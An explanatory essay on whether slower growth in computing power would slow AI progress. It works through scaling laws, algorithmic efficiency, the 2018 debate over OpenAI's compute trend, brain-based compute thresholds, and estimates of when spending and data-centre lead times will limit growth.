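# Would slower growth in computing power slow AI progress? How to weigh the arguments in a forecast

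## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The amount used for the leading systems has grown several-fold a year since the early 2010s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes most of that growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. Spending cannot rise that fast for long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars, almost 1% of world output. If that investment grew 2.5-fold every year, it would equal today's world output in five years. At 70% a year, the recent pace of the largest cloud companies, it would take just under nine. Well before then, developers will have to add compute more slowly, unless AI makes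 the world economy grow much faster.

A compute slowdown is a fall in the yearly growth rate of compute while the amount still rises. Whether one would slow AI progress, and by how much, matters to forecasters because most of them extend a past trend. They often use the trend in time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute grew exponentially over the same years and arguably drove the trend. Anyone who extends this trend to 2030 therefore also makes an assumption about compute, often without stating it.

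Other projections extrapolate growth in the inputs themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest training runs will use roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if they keep growing fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure that also counts better methods, and projects a ten-billion-fold increase in a decade if growth continues at tenfold a year.

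### What compute is and where it goes

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them using many examples until the model performs well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. By Epoch AI's count, AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10^23. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, about 200 million times as much as AlexNet took.

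Counting chips is an easier way to measure the computing power of a whole company or country. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert the counts to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, divides its compute among three uses. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into research runs that do not themselves produce a released model, such as trials of new methods, small rehearsals of a large run, and the training of models kept in-house. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the developer's own work.

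The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a minority of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which final training runs took 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the dollars spent. Even so, a developer whose total compute stopped growing could make its next final run several times larger by taking chips from experiments, though it would then discover fewer improvements to its methods. A forecaster therefore needs to know which of the three uses of compute has slowed.

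### Spending times price-performance

Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys. The compute a developer can afford is its spending multiplied by price-performance, so the growth factors of spending and price-performance multiply as well.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run when a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, so the run uses 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the developer spends 2.5 times as much and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, the annual growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade. The new run costs $250 million and uses 3.75 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute has grown by a factor of 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, usually rounded to "about 4×". Higher spending accounts for about 70% of this growth, measured in doublings. If the budget then stays at $250 million, compute grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year and doubles about every 20 months instead of every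 six.

Price-performance improves because the speed of new chips rises faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, and does roughly 200 times the work. Epoch AI found that the average dollar bought 49% more chip performance each year from 2023 to 2025, but nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Because gains come this unevenly, one or two flat years are weak evidence that the trend has ended.

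A training run can also grow because it lasts longer. Epoch AI broke down the growth of large runs since 2018 into more chips (1.7× a year), faster chips (1.4×) and longer runs (1.5×). Run length has the least room left to grow. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a reason: a run cannot use better methods found after it starts, so the faster researchers find them, the more improvements a long run misses. Redwood Research left out run length and multiplied spending growth of 2.6× by price-performance growth of 1.35×. It therefore expected training compute to grow about 3.5× a year, compared with a measured trend of 4.5× at the time.

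### Slower growth, no growth and decline

People often use "slowing" or "flattening" to describe quite different changes in the growth of compute. In the table, compute doubles every six months for two years and then follows one of four paths.

| Path after year 2 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues (doubles every six months) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
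| Growth slows (doubles every year) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Growth stops | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Stock shrinks (by a quarter a year) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

Only the second path is a compute slowdown. Developers on it add 16 units in year 3 and 64 in year 5, more than the 12 they added in year 2, when growth was fastest. But they end year 5 with an eighth of what they would have had on the old trend. They reach 128 units a year and a half late and will reach 1,024 three years late, so the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

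If spending stays flat, the stock of AI compute still grows, so developers are not on the third path. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it was 1 at the start of that year, buyers added 2 and finished with 3. If they then spend the same amount every year, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, they add 3, then 4.5, then 6.75. The stock goes from 3 to 6, to 10.5, to 17.25. Its growth falls from 200% a year to 100%, 75% and 64%, and keeps falling towards 50%. Accounting for chips that wear out would lower all these figures somewhat. The stock would shrink only if owners retired chips faster than they replaced them. With price-performance still rising, that would take a very deep cut in spending or an interruption in supply.

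Even with a fixed stock of chips, a developer can make progress by training a new model each year that uses what its researchers have learned since the last one.

Lead time is the delay between deciding to fund more compute and having a model that used it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, and training comes after that. Models released this year therefore reflect budgets that companies set some years ago. Redwood Research guesses that a slowdown in compute would take perhaps two or three more years to slow AI progress.

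### Scaling laws and better algorithms

A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a widely used one, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so more compute allows a larger N and D, which shrinks the two fractions and smoothly lowers the error towards E, a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Each time the error above E is cut by the same proportion, compute must be multiplied by roughly the same factor, so the amount of compute added grows by that factor with each cut. If the factor is ten, one cut might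 take compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, adding 9 × 10^24 operations, and the next would add 9 × 10^25.

This is why progress can look steady while the compute it requires grows exponentially, and why the growth rate of compute matters more than the amount. If methods stay fixed and each step of progress takes ten times as much compute as the last, a developer whose compute quadruples every year takes a step every 20 months. If compute doubles every year, a step takes 3.3 years, and if it grows 1.5× a year, a step takes 5.7 years.

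Lower prediction error is only loosely linked to useful ability. Whitfill and colleagues looked for this link in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share their methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The line's slope is an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Two families are a small sample, and most of the time horizons were converted from other benchmark scores. Genewein and colleagues also note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

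Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated from language models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP with that method is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for price-performance and 3 for algorithmic progress to get a growth factor of 11.25 a year for effective compute, which they round down to ten.

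The single estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, which have improved some abilities far more than others. It also does not show how algorithmic progress varies with scale. Some advances are scale-dependent improvements, methods whose advantage grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that for a tiny 10^16 FLOP run, algorithmic progress might be only a factor of 20, less than hardware progress. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, algorithmic progress is partly a result of growing compute.

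That dependence makes a large difference to the forecast. At the rates above, effective compute doubles about 3.5 times a year. If spending stops growing but algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, or about 2.2 doublings. Whitfill and colleagues instead build a model in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons too. On that assumption, algorithmic progress slows along with compute, and effective compute doubles only about 1.1 times a year. The halt in spending growth therefore slows the growth of effective compute by a little over a third in the first case and by more than two-thirds in the second.

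### The two arguments and the steps of a forecast

The argument from costly computation is that past progress depended on compute that grew several-fold a year, and that developers paid for this growth by raising their budgets, which cannot keep rising so fast. On this view, as budgets level off, larger training runs and experiments will come more slowly, and so will better models.

The argument from commercial interest is that budgets have risen because companies see that AI is worth a great deal of money. On this view, the money to be made attracts investors, talented people and competitors, who will speed up progress by buying more chips and finding better methods.

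The disagreement is an old one: in 2018 OpenAI presented the rise in compute as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems, and Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied with another reading. The two arguments are less independent than they look, because revenue has a part in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue, and that capability gains would then depend more on algorithms. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, puts the limit at about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. So a forecaster cannot simply pick a side, and has to work through a series of narrower judgements:

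1. Decide what one may infer from a fast rise in compute, which could be a sign of momentum or of an effort that nobody can keep up.
2. Find how fast compute is growing now, and when spending, chip supply or lead times will slow it.
3. Judge whether commercial interest will speed progress up, beyond the chips it has already paid for.
4. Estimate how far better algorithms depend on more compute.
5. Judge whether AI systems that do AI research can make up for missing compute.
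6. Turn a path for compute into a forecast of capabilities, with dates and a range of error.
7. Check the forecast against times when compute was short.
8. Separate the conclusions that the evidence supports from the open ones, and name the observations that would settle the rest.

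## Deciding what a fast rise in compute says about future progress

A fast rise in compute is not enough to show whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. Forecasters argued over this in 2018 and 2019, after OpenAI measured how fast the largest training runs were growing. The same arguments apply to any new figure for compute growth, and later events have tested several of them.

### OpenAI's measurement

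OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, in 2017. Over that time, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, or about tenfold a year. The original wording, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, it put the doubling time at 18 months, which would have raised compute only 12-fold. OpenAI later changed these doubling times to 3.4 months for AI training and two years for Moore's law. The estimates for single runs could be off by a factor of two or three, which matters little compared with 300,000-fold growth.

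OpenAI observed that in many areas more compute led predictably to better performance. It concluded that people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities" as long as the trend continued. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, also used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might plausibly arrive soon.

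In the post, OpenAI was more cautious than many of its readers. It attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and accepted that cost would eventually limit this. It also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. An appendix listed important results that had needed little compute, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was introduced in a 2017 paper. Training the model in that paper took about one twenty-thousandth as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero.

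### The case for expecting a slowdown

Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that the data more naturally supported the opposite conclusion. His argument runs as follows, with the second premise, which he left unstated, written out:

1. Growing compute is one of the main causes of AI progress, as OpenAI also assumed.
2. People already know how much progress AI has made since 2012, and the new data do not change that.
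3. Compute grew faster than people thought, so a given increase in compute brought less progress than they thought.
4. Faster growth is harder to keep up, so people also overestimated how long the growth could last.
5. Therefore, unless something important changes, progress should slow down fairly soon, and AI will be less advanced by then than people expected.

Garfinkel supported this by comparing AI with other fields in which research spending rises quickly. One example is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the drug industry's name for the observation that new drugs have been developed at only a steady pace, although research spending has grown exponentially and the tools have become much more powerful. Garfinkel also cited "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2018 paper by Bloom and colleagues with similarly gloomy conclusions about agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing.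 In such fields, people almost always treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign for future progress. Anyone who treats them as a good sign in AI should therefore explain why AI is different.

The comparison gives a reasonable starting assumption, but it does not show that a slowdown is near. Semiconductors are among the fields where research productivity has fallen, yet the amount of computation a dollar bought doubled about every two years from 1960 until sometime after 2000. Progress can stay steady for decades if funding keeps up with the rising cost of each advance.

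AI also lacks an agreed unit of output, so it is hard to tell whether its research productivity is falling. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) raised this problem with Hernandez, who worked on OpenAI's post. If inputs grow exponentially and abilities grow only linearly, AI looks like the other fields. Hernandez answered that it depends on what one counts. The money companies made from AI seemed to him to be growing exponentially, while major insights seemed to arrive at a roughly constant rate.

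Garfinkel also cautioned that OpenAI's data cover only the projects with the most compute, which weakens both readings. If progress depends more on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the data are little help in predicting future progress. The transformer, for example, came from a small run that a count of the largest runs leaves out.

### Whether compute reaches a needed level first

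Someone could accept all of this and still expect powerful AI soon. Advanced AI may require some threshold of compute, and abilities below that threshold may be a poor guide to what happens above it. If so, poor returns so far matter less than whether compute passes the threshold before it stops growing.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, then proposed several such thresholds. The first is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. With this much compute, and with a learning algorithm, built-in knowledge and data as good as a child's, an AI system should learn to solve roughly the problems that an 18-year-old can solve. Carey used a median estimate of 10^18 operations per second for simulating a brain. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the threshold is about 6 × 10^26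 FLOP.

The second threshold allows for AI systems that learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best humans. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of play. Simulating a brain for 300 years would take about 10^28 FLOP. Carey also considered simulating the evolution of the brain, which would take at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP and would remain out of reach for decades. He guessed that AGI would be easier than simulating evolution, but could not tell whether it would arrive before or after there was enough compute for the 300-year simulation.

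Garfinkel had considered this kind of argument and set out three things that it must do:

- (a) estimate the compute needed, using evidence that has nothing to do with current returns on compute;
- (b) show that this much compute will be available before its growth hits a limit;
- (c) show that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large part of what humans do.

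He thought it very hard to make all three convincing at once. The first is hard because estimates of the brain's computation differ so much that the 18-year threshold ranges from about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to about 6 × 10^33. The third is hard because Carey's thresholds assume a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and nobody knew how far the algorithms of 2018 were from that.

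Hernandez offered some support for the third condition. In his view, human brains look mostly like chimpanzee brains with about four times the compute, yet are far more capable, so a modest increase in compute might sometimes bring a large gain in ability. He acknowledged that people dispute this account of the brain. Even if it is right, forecasters can't use it to predict where such a jump would occur for AI.

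### How well people knew what AI could do

*On AI and Compute*, an online essay from March 2019, questioned Garfinkel's second premise, that people already knew how much progress AI had made. It used the simple formula capability = compute × algorithms. If compute is much higher than people thought, they must also change their estimate of capability, algorithms, or both. Garfinkel lowered his estimate of algorithms. The essay argued that people could also raise their estimate of capability, because they observe it only roughly, but conceded that Garfinkel's revision was probably the right default.

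The more uncertain an estimate was, the more it should change in response to the surprise. Suppose someone expected compute to rise 12-fold, then learned that it was 25,000 times higher than expected. Suppose also that their estimate of capability could be off by a factor of 3, and their estimate of algorithms by a factor of 30. The standard rule for combining uncertain estimates divides the surprise, on a logarithmic scale, in proportion to the square of each uncertainty. The estimate of capability then rises by a factor of about 2.6, while the estimate of algorithms falls by a factor of about 9,600. The two would change by the same factor only if the person had been equally unsure of both.

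Commenters on the essay objected that people could observe capability quite well. One wrote that researchers do not judge a result only by how impressive it sounds. Many researchers were unmoved when a program called Go-Explore achieved a very high score in a difficult video game, because its method relied on convenient assumptions. On this view, people who had forecast AI by extending the progress they saw, without knowing how much compute it had taken, should move their forecasts later. The essay's author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if people had had a suitable measure of capability and had known roughly where AI stood on it.

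Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability". The essay's formula measures capability as effective compute, while the commenters meant what a system can do. Someone can know exactly how well a program plays Go without knowing how its effective compute compares with a brain's. The essay's reply therefore helps only forecasters who measure the remaining distance in effective compute, and they are already making a threshold argument.

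The essay did compare AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, with an animal. It used lower estimates of the brain's computation, around 10^16 operations per second, which are based on the work a brain region does rather than the computation needed to simulate its biology. By that measure, AlphaZero's compute was about level with a blackbird's. A commenter replied that blackbirds seem vastly more impressive, because they cope with the real world, learn without millions of attempts and appear to show some common sense. If AlphaZero had a blackbird's compute but not its abilities, its algorithms were worse than the bird's, which supports Garfinkel's side.

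### How earlier beliefs decide the direction

Hernandez called the data a "modest update towards more progress". He said the answer was not obvious and thought it depended a good deal on what a person already believed.

Suppose that in late 2017 two forecasters think the compute used in the largest training runs has followed Moore's law since AlexNet, growing 12-fold. They then learn that it has grown 300,000-fold. To keep the arithmetic simple, both credit all progress to compute and assume that every tenfold increase brings the same amount of progress.

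The first forecaster extends past progress. She thinks AGI is two steps away, each as large as the advance from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Before seeing the data, she thinks each step takes 12 times as much compute, so two steps take 144 times as much, which would take 11 years at the speed of Moore's law. After seeing the data, she thinks each step takes 300,000 times as much compute, so two take 90 billion times as much. But compute is growing tenfold a year, so she still expects to wait 11 years. The lower returns to compute and its faster growth cancel out, because together they have to produce the progress she has already seen.

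Her forecast changes only when she considers how long the growth can last. If compute grows tenfold a year for four more years and then only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that better price-performance alone would bring, the two steps now take 43 years.

The second forecaster believes that AGI needs 10^28 FLOP, Carey's 300-year threshold, regardless of how much progress past increases in compute have brought. Before seeing the data, he thinks the largest training run used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so he expects to reach the threshold in 46 years. He then learns that the largest run used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and that compute is growing far faster than he thought. His estimate falls to five years, or to nine if growth slows after four years.

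| Years until AGI | Before the data | After, if growth stays tenfold | After, if growth drops to 1.5-fold in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who extends past progress | 11 | 11 | 43 |
| Forecaster who expects a threshold | 46 | 5 | 9 |

Given the same data, the first forecast should therefore stay the same or move much later, and the second should move much earlier. A third forecaster, who already knew how fast compute was growing, should not change their forecast.

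The 43-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all progress came from compute. If better methods had produced half of past progress, and continued to contribute at the same rate after compute slowed, the first forecaster's wait would be about 16 years. Lower returns on compute do not delay her forecast by themselves, but they affect how much a slowdown in compute would delay it, as does the share of progress that comes from other sources.

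### What happened after 2018

Garfinkel and Carey were right that growth of tenfold a year could not last. In 2018, Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing kinds of hardware. If it had, the largest training run would have used nearly 10^29 FLOP by mid-2023. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much, and it was for Grok 4, which xAI released two years later, in 2025. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the largest runs grew just under threefold a year on average. They hardly grew at first, but Epoch AI puts growth for leading language models since 2020 at about fivefold a year.

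Garfinkel's other expectation, that AI would prove underwhelming when growth slowed, has held up badly. METR's time horizons rose quickly and steadily through 2025, while compute grew far more slowly than in OpenAI's data. Possible reasons are that developers put their compute into language models, where it brought better returns than in the earlier systems, and that methods improved quickly. But no measure of ability covers both 2012–2018 and the years since, so progress may have slowed and still been fast enough to impress people.

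Compute also reached the brain-based thresholds, though later than the old trend implied. *On AI and Compute* put the 18-year threshold at about 10^25 FLOP and correctly predicted that a project would reach it within five years even if growth slowed. If compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3 in 2020, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* now tracks the models above this level. Grok 4 came close to Carey's median figure of 6 × 10^26 FLOP after about seven years. Carey had expected the largest run to reach that figure within 3.5 years if the trend continued.

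Abilities did not suddenly jump at either point. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, describes progress since 2020 as mostly smooth, except for a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering. Compute estimates based on the brain may still be a useful rough guide to when AI will be able to do a wide range of human work.

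The same post reviews the best-known threshold forecast, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra weighted several estimates of the compute that AGI would need, most of them based on biology, and calculated when effective compute would reach those levels. Her central date was in the 2050s. Her figures for spending and price-performance were close to what happened, but she expected better algorithms to multiply effective compute by only 1.3 a year, and the later estimate is 3. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to an error of about 230-fold. When a later analyst put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

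So even if a threshold argument meets Garfinkel's condition about available compute, the forecaster still has to estimate how fast algorithms will improve.

Critics think the review is too kind to Cotra's thresholds. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, another 2026 essay, argues that the hard part is estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, looked at how she estimated the gap between AI algorithms and the brain. She compared human technology with nature, for example dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020. This is a good objection to the method, because the comparisons would have given much the same gap whether the algorithms were good or bad. Whether the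 thresholds were too high or too low will stay uncertain until researchers can say how much compute AGI took.

### Counting the same growth twice

Forecasters often mistakenly count compute growth twice, first as evidence that progress is fast and again as a reason to expect it to become faster. Suppose a forecaster starts from the time-horizon trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. That multiplies it by 3.3 a year, or by about 35 in three years. The forecaster then reads that training compute is growing fivefold a year and raises the estimate to match, which gives 125-fold growth in three years. But compute was already growing that fast while the horizons were getting longer, so the 3.3 includes its effect. Compute growth is a reason to expect faster progress than the trend only if compute will grow faster than it did while the trend formed.

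Pessimists can make the same kind of mistake. In the worked example, the first forecaster learns that each step takes 300,000 times as much compute. If she combines this with her old belief that compute follows Moore's law, she gets a wait of 55 years instead of 11. She has used the data to lower her estimate of the returns to compute, but not to raise her estimate of how fast compute grows.

The double counting is harder to notice when the forecaster measures progress in money. Hernandez suggested investment as one sign of how much value AI was creating, since investors pay for profits they expect later. Koehler pointed out that investment is almost the same thing as the compute it buys, so a forecaster who treats compute as the input cannot treat investment as the output. Test results and revenue from customers are safer measures of output to compare with compute, though revenue needs some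 care too, because companies spend part of it on more chips.

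## Finding how fast compute is growing and when growth will slow

To avoid counting compute growth twice, a forecaster has to know how fast compute is growing now and when that rate will fall. The current rate depends on what one measures. Compute in the chips manufacturers sell is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold.

### Choosing a growth rate

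| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Use in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs, in FLOP | 5× (range 4–6×) | since 2020 | Capabilities of new models |
| AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, in H100-equivalents | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | since 2024 | Growth that all developers together can keep up |
| AI chips installed worldwide, in H100-equivalents | about 3× | 2025 | How much AI the world can train and run |
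| Largest single data centre, in H100-equivalents | 3.3× (range 2.3–5.1×) | since August 2024 | Largest run that fits at one site |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, in dollars | 3× | recent years | When money could run short |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, in dollars | 4× | since 2023 | When money could run short |

The rates for training runs and chip sales come from the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the rates for spending come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

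Training runs bear most directly on what new models can do, but Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, notes that little information is available about the leading companies' models after early 2025. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, one of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would exist by now.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests why no company had confirmed a training run of even 10^27 operations. Such a run would occupy chips for months, and most companies would have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models, such as training them to reason. The hardware is no longer an obstacle. The Colossus 2 data centre, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each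 capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 30% of top speed for two months, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations. So either developers have not disclosed their largest runs or they have chosen to use their chips differently. Until more is known, the fivefold rate describes 2020 to early 2025 better than 2026.

The growth rate for the largest single data centre is estimated from only ten past record sizes, several of them at the same sites. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates of the sites within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1×. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, somewhat below the roughly 5 million on the trend line for that date. A large site does not guarantee a large training run, because its owner may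 divide the chips among many jobs.

Forecasters often go wrong by comparing dollars with computing power. OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. During 2025, the power capacity of its data centres rose about 3.2-fold, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing power rose about 4.5-fold. These growth rates differ because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, and because spending over a year lags behind capacity at the end of it. If price-performance improves at its recent rate of 49% a year, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending could mean sixfold growth in computing power. It could also mean much less, since the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

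Another common error is to compare growth in chip sales with growth in the installed stock. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips was doubling every seven months. In October, Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The longer doubling time doesn't by itself show a slowdown, because the two figures measure different things. The January trend also started in 2022, so it included the surge of 2023.

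Suppose the world had 1 unit of compute at the end of 2024 and bought 2 more in 2025, tripling the stock. If sales then grow 2.5× every year, the world buys 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. The stock rises from 3 to 8 and then to 20.5, so its annual growth falls from 3× to 2.7× and then 2.6×, even though sales keep growing at the same rate.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The data do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. For now, growth of 2.5× a year fits the spending figures. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and multiplying that by 1.49× annual growth in compute per dollar gives 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5.

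### Dating the slowdown by what developers can afford

Carey's 2018 calculation uses only the cost of the largest run, how fast that cost is rising, and the most anyone could pay. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

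He set the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all its research in a year. That is 2,000 times $10 million, or 3.3 tenfold increases, so a company would reach it after 3.7 to 4.6 years, in 2022 or early 2023. For the US government he used $200 billion, about 1% of the country's output and close to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. That is 4.3 tenfold increases, so the government would reach it in 2023 or 2024. If special-purpose chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer.

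The trend ended long before any run came near these ceilings. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, less than a twentieth of Carey's lower ceiling. Carey allowed for this by describing his dates as upper bounds. But we can infer little from a ceiling about when growth will stop. Companies could have spent $20 billion on a run in 2022, but none thought it worthwhile.

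Total spending, however, has passed both of Carey's ceilings for a single training run. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of that year. These totals are not directly comparable with Carey's ceilings because they pay for many training runs and experiments and for serving customers.

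The same calculation with newer numbers gives future dates. Suppose the largest run cost $500 million in mid-2025, and that 1% of US output is now about $300 billion. *Data on AI Models* gave 2.4× as the yearly growth in training costs, and *Trends in AI* now gives 3.5×. At the faster rate, the cost reaches $20 billion in 2028 and $300 billion in 2030. At the slower rate, it reaches those amounts in 2029 and 2032. As in 2018, growth in training budgets could stay on trend until these dates at the latest, and it may well slow sooner.

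### Dating it by lead times

In 2025, Edelman and Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that growth would slow before companies reached any such ceiling. Investors are unsure how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. They will therefore pay for a smaller increase, see how the resulting products sell, and only then decide whether to pay for more. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction:

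| Compute investment by one developer | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
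| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so each adds about a year.

Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which then probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 5.3 years to grow 67-fold to a trillion dollars' worth, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035.

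Adding one year for each tenfold increase in compute gives a total delay of less than two years, not five. The longer delay comes from adding up the longer waits over successive rounds of growth. One way to get 2035 is to assume that compute grows by the same factor in every lead time and that the lead time starts at one year. By the time compute has grown tenfold, the lead time is two years and growth is half as fast, so reaching the full cluster takes about ten years. But the table gives a lead time of two to three years for a developer of OpenAI's size. If the lead time starts at two years, adding another year is a smaller proportional change, and the cluster arrives around 2033. Edelman and Ho also thought that each tenfold increase might add only four months, which moves the date to 2032 even if the lead time starts at one year.

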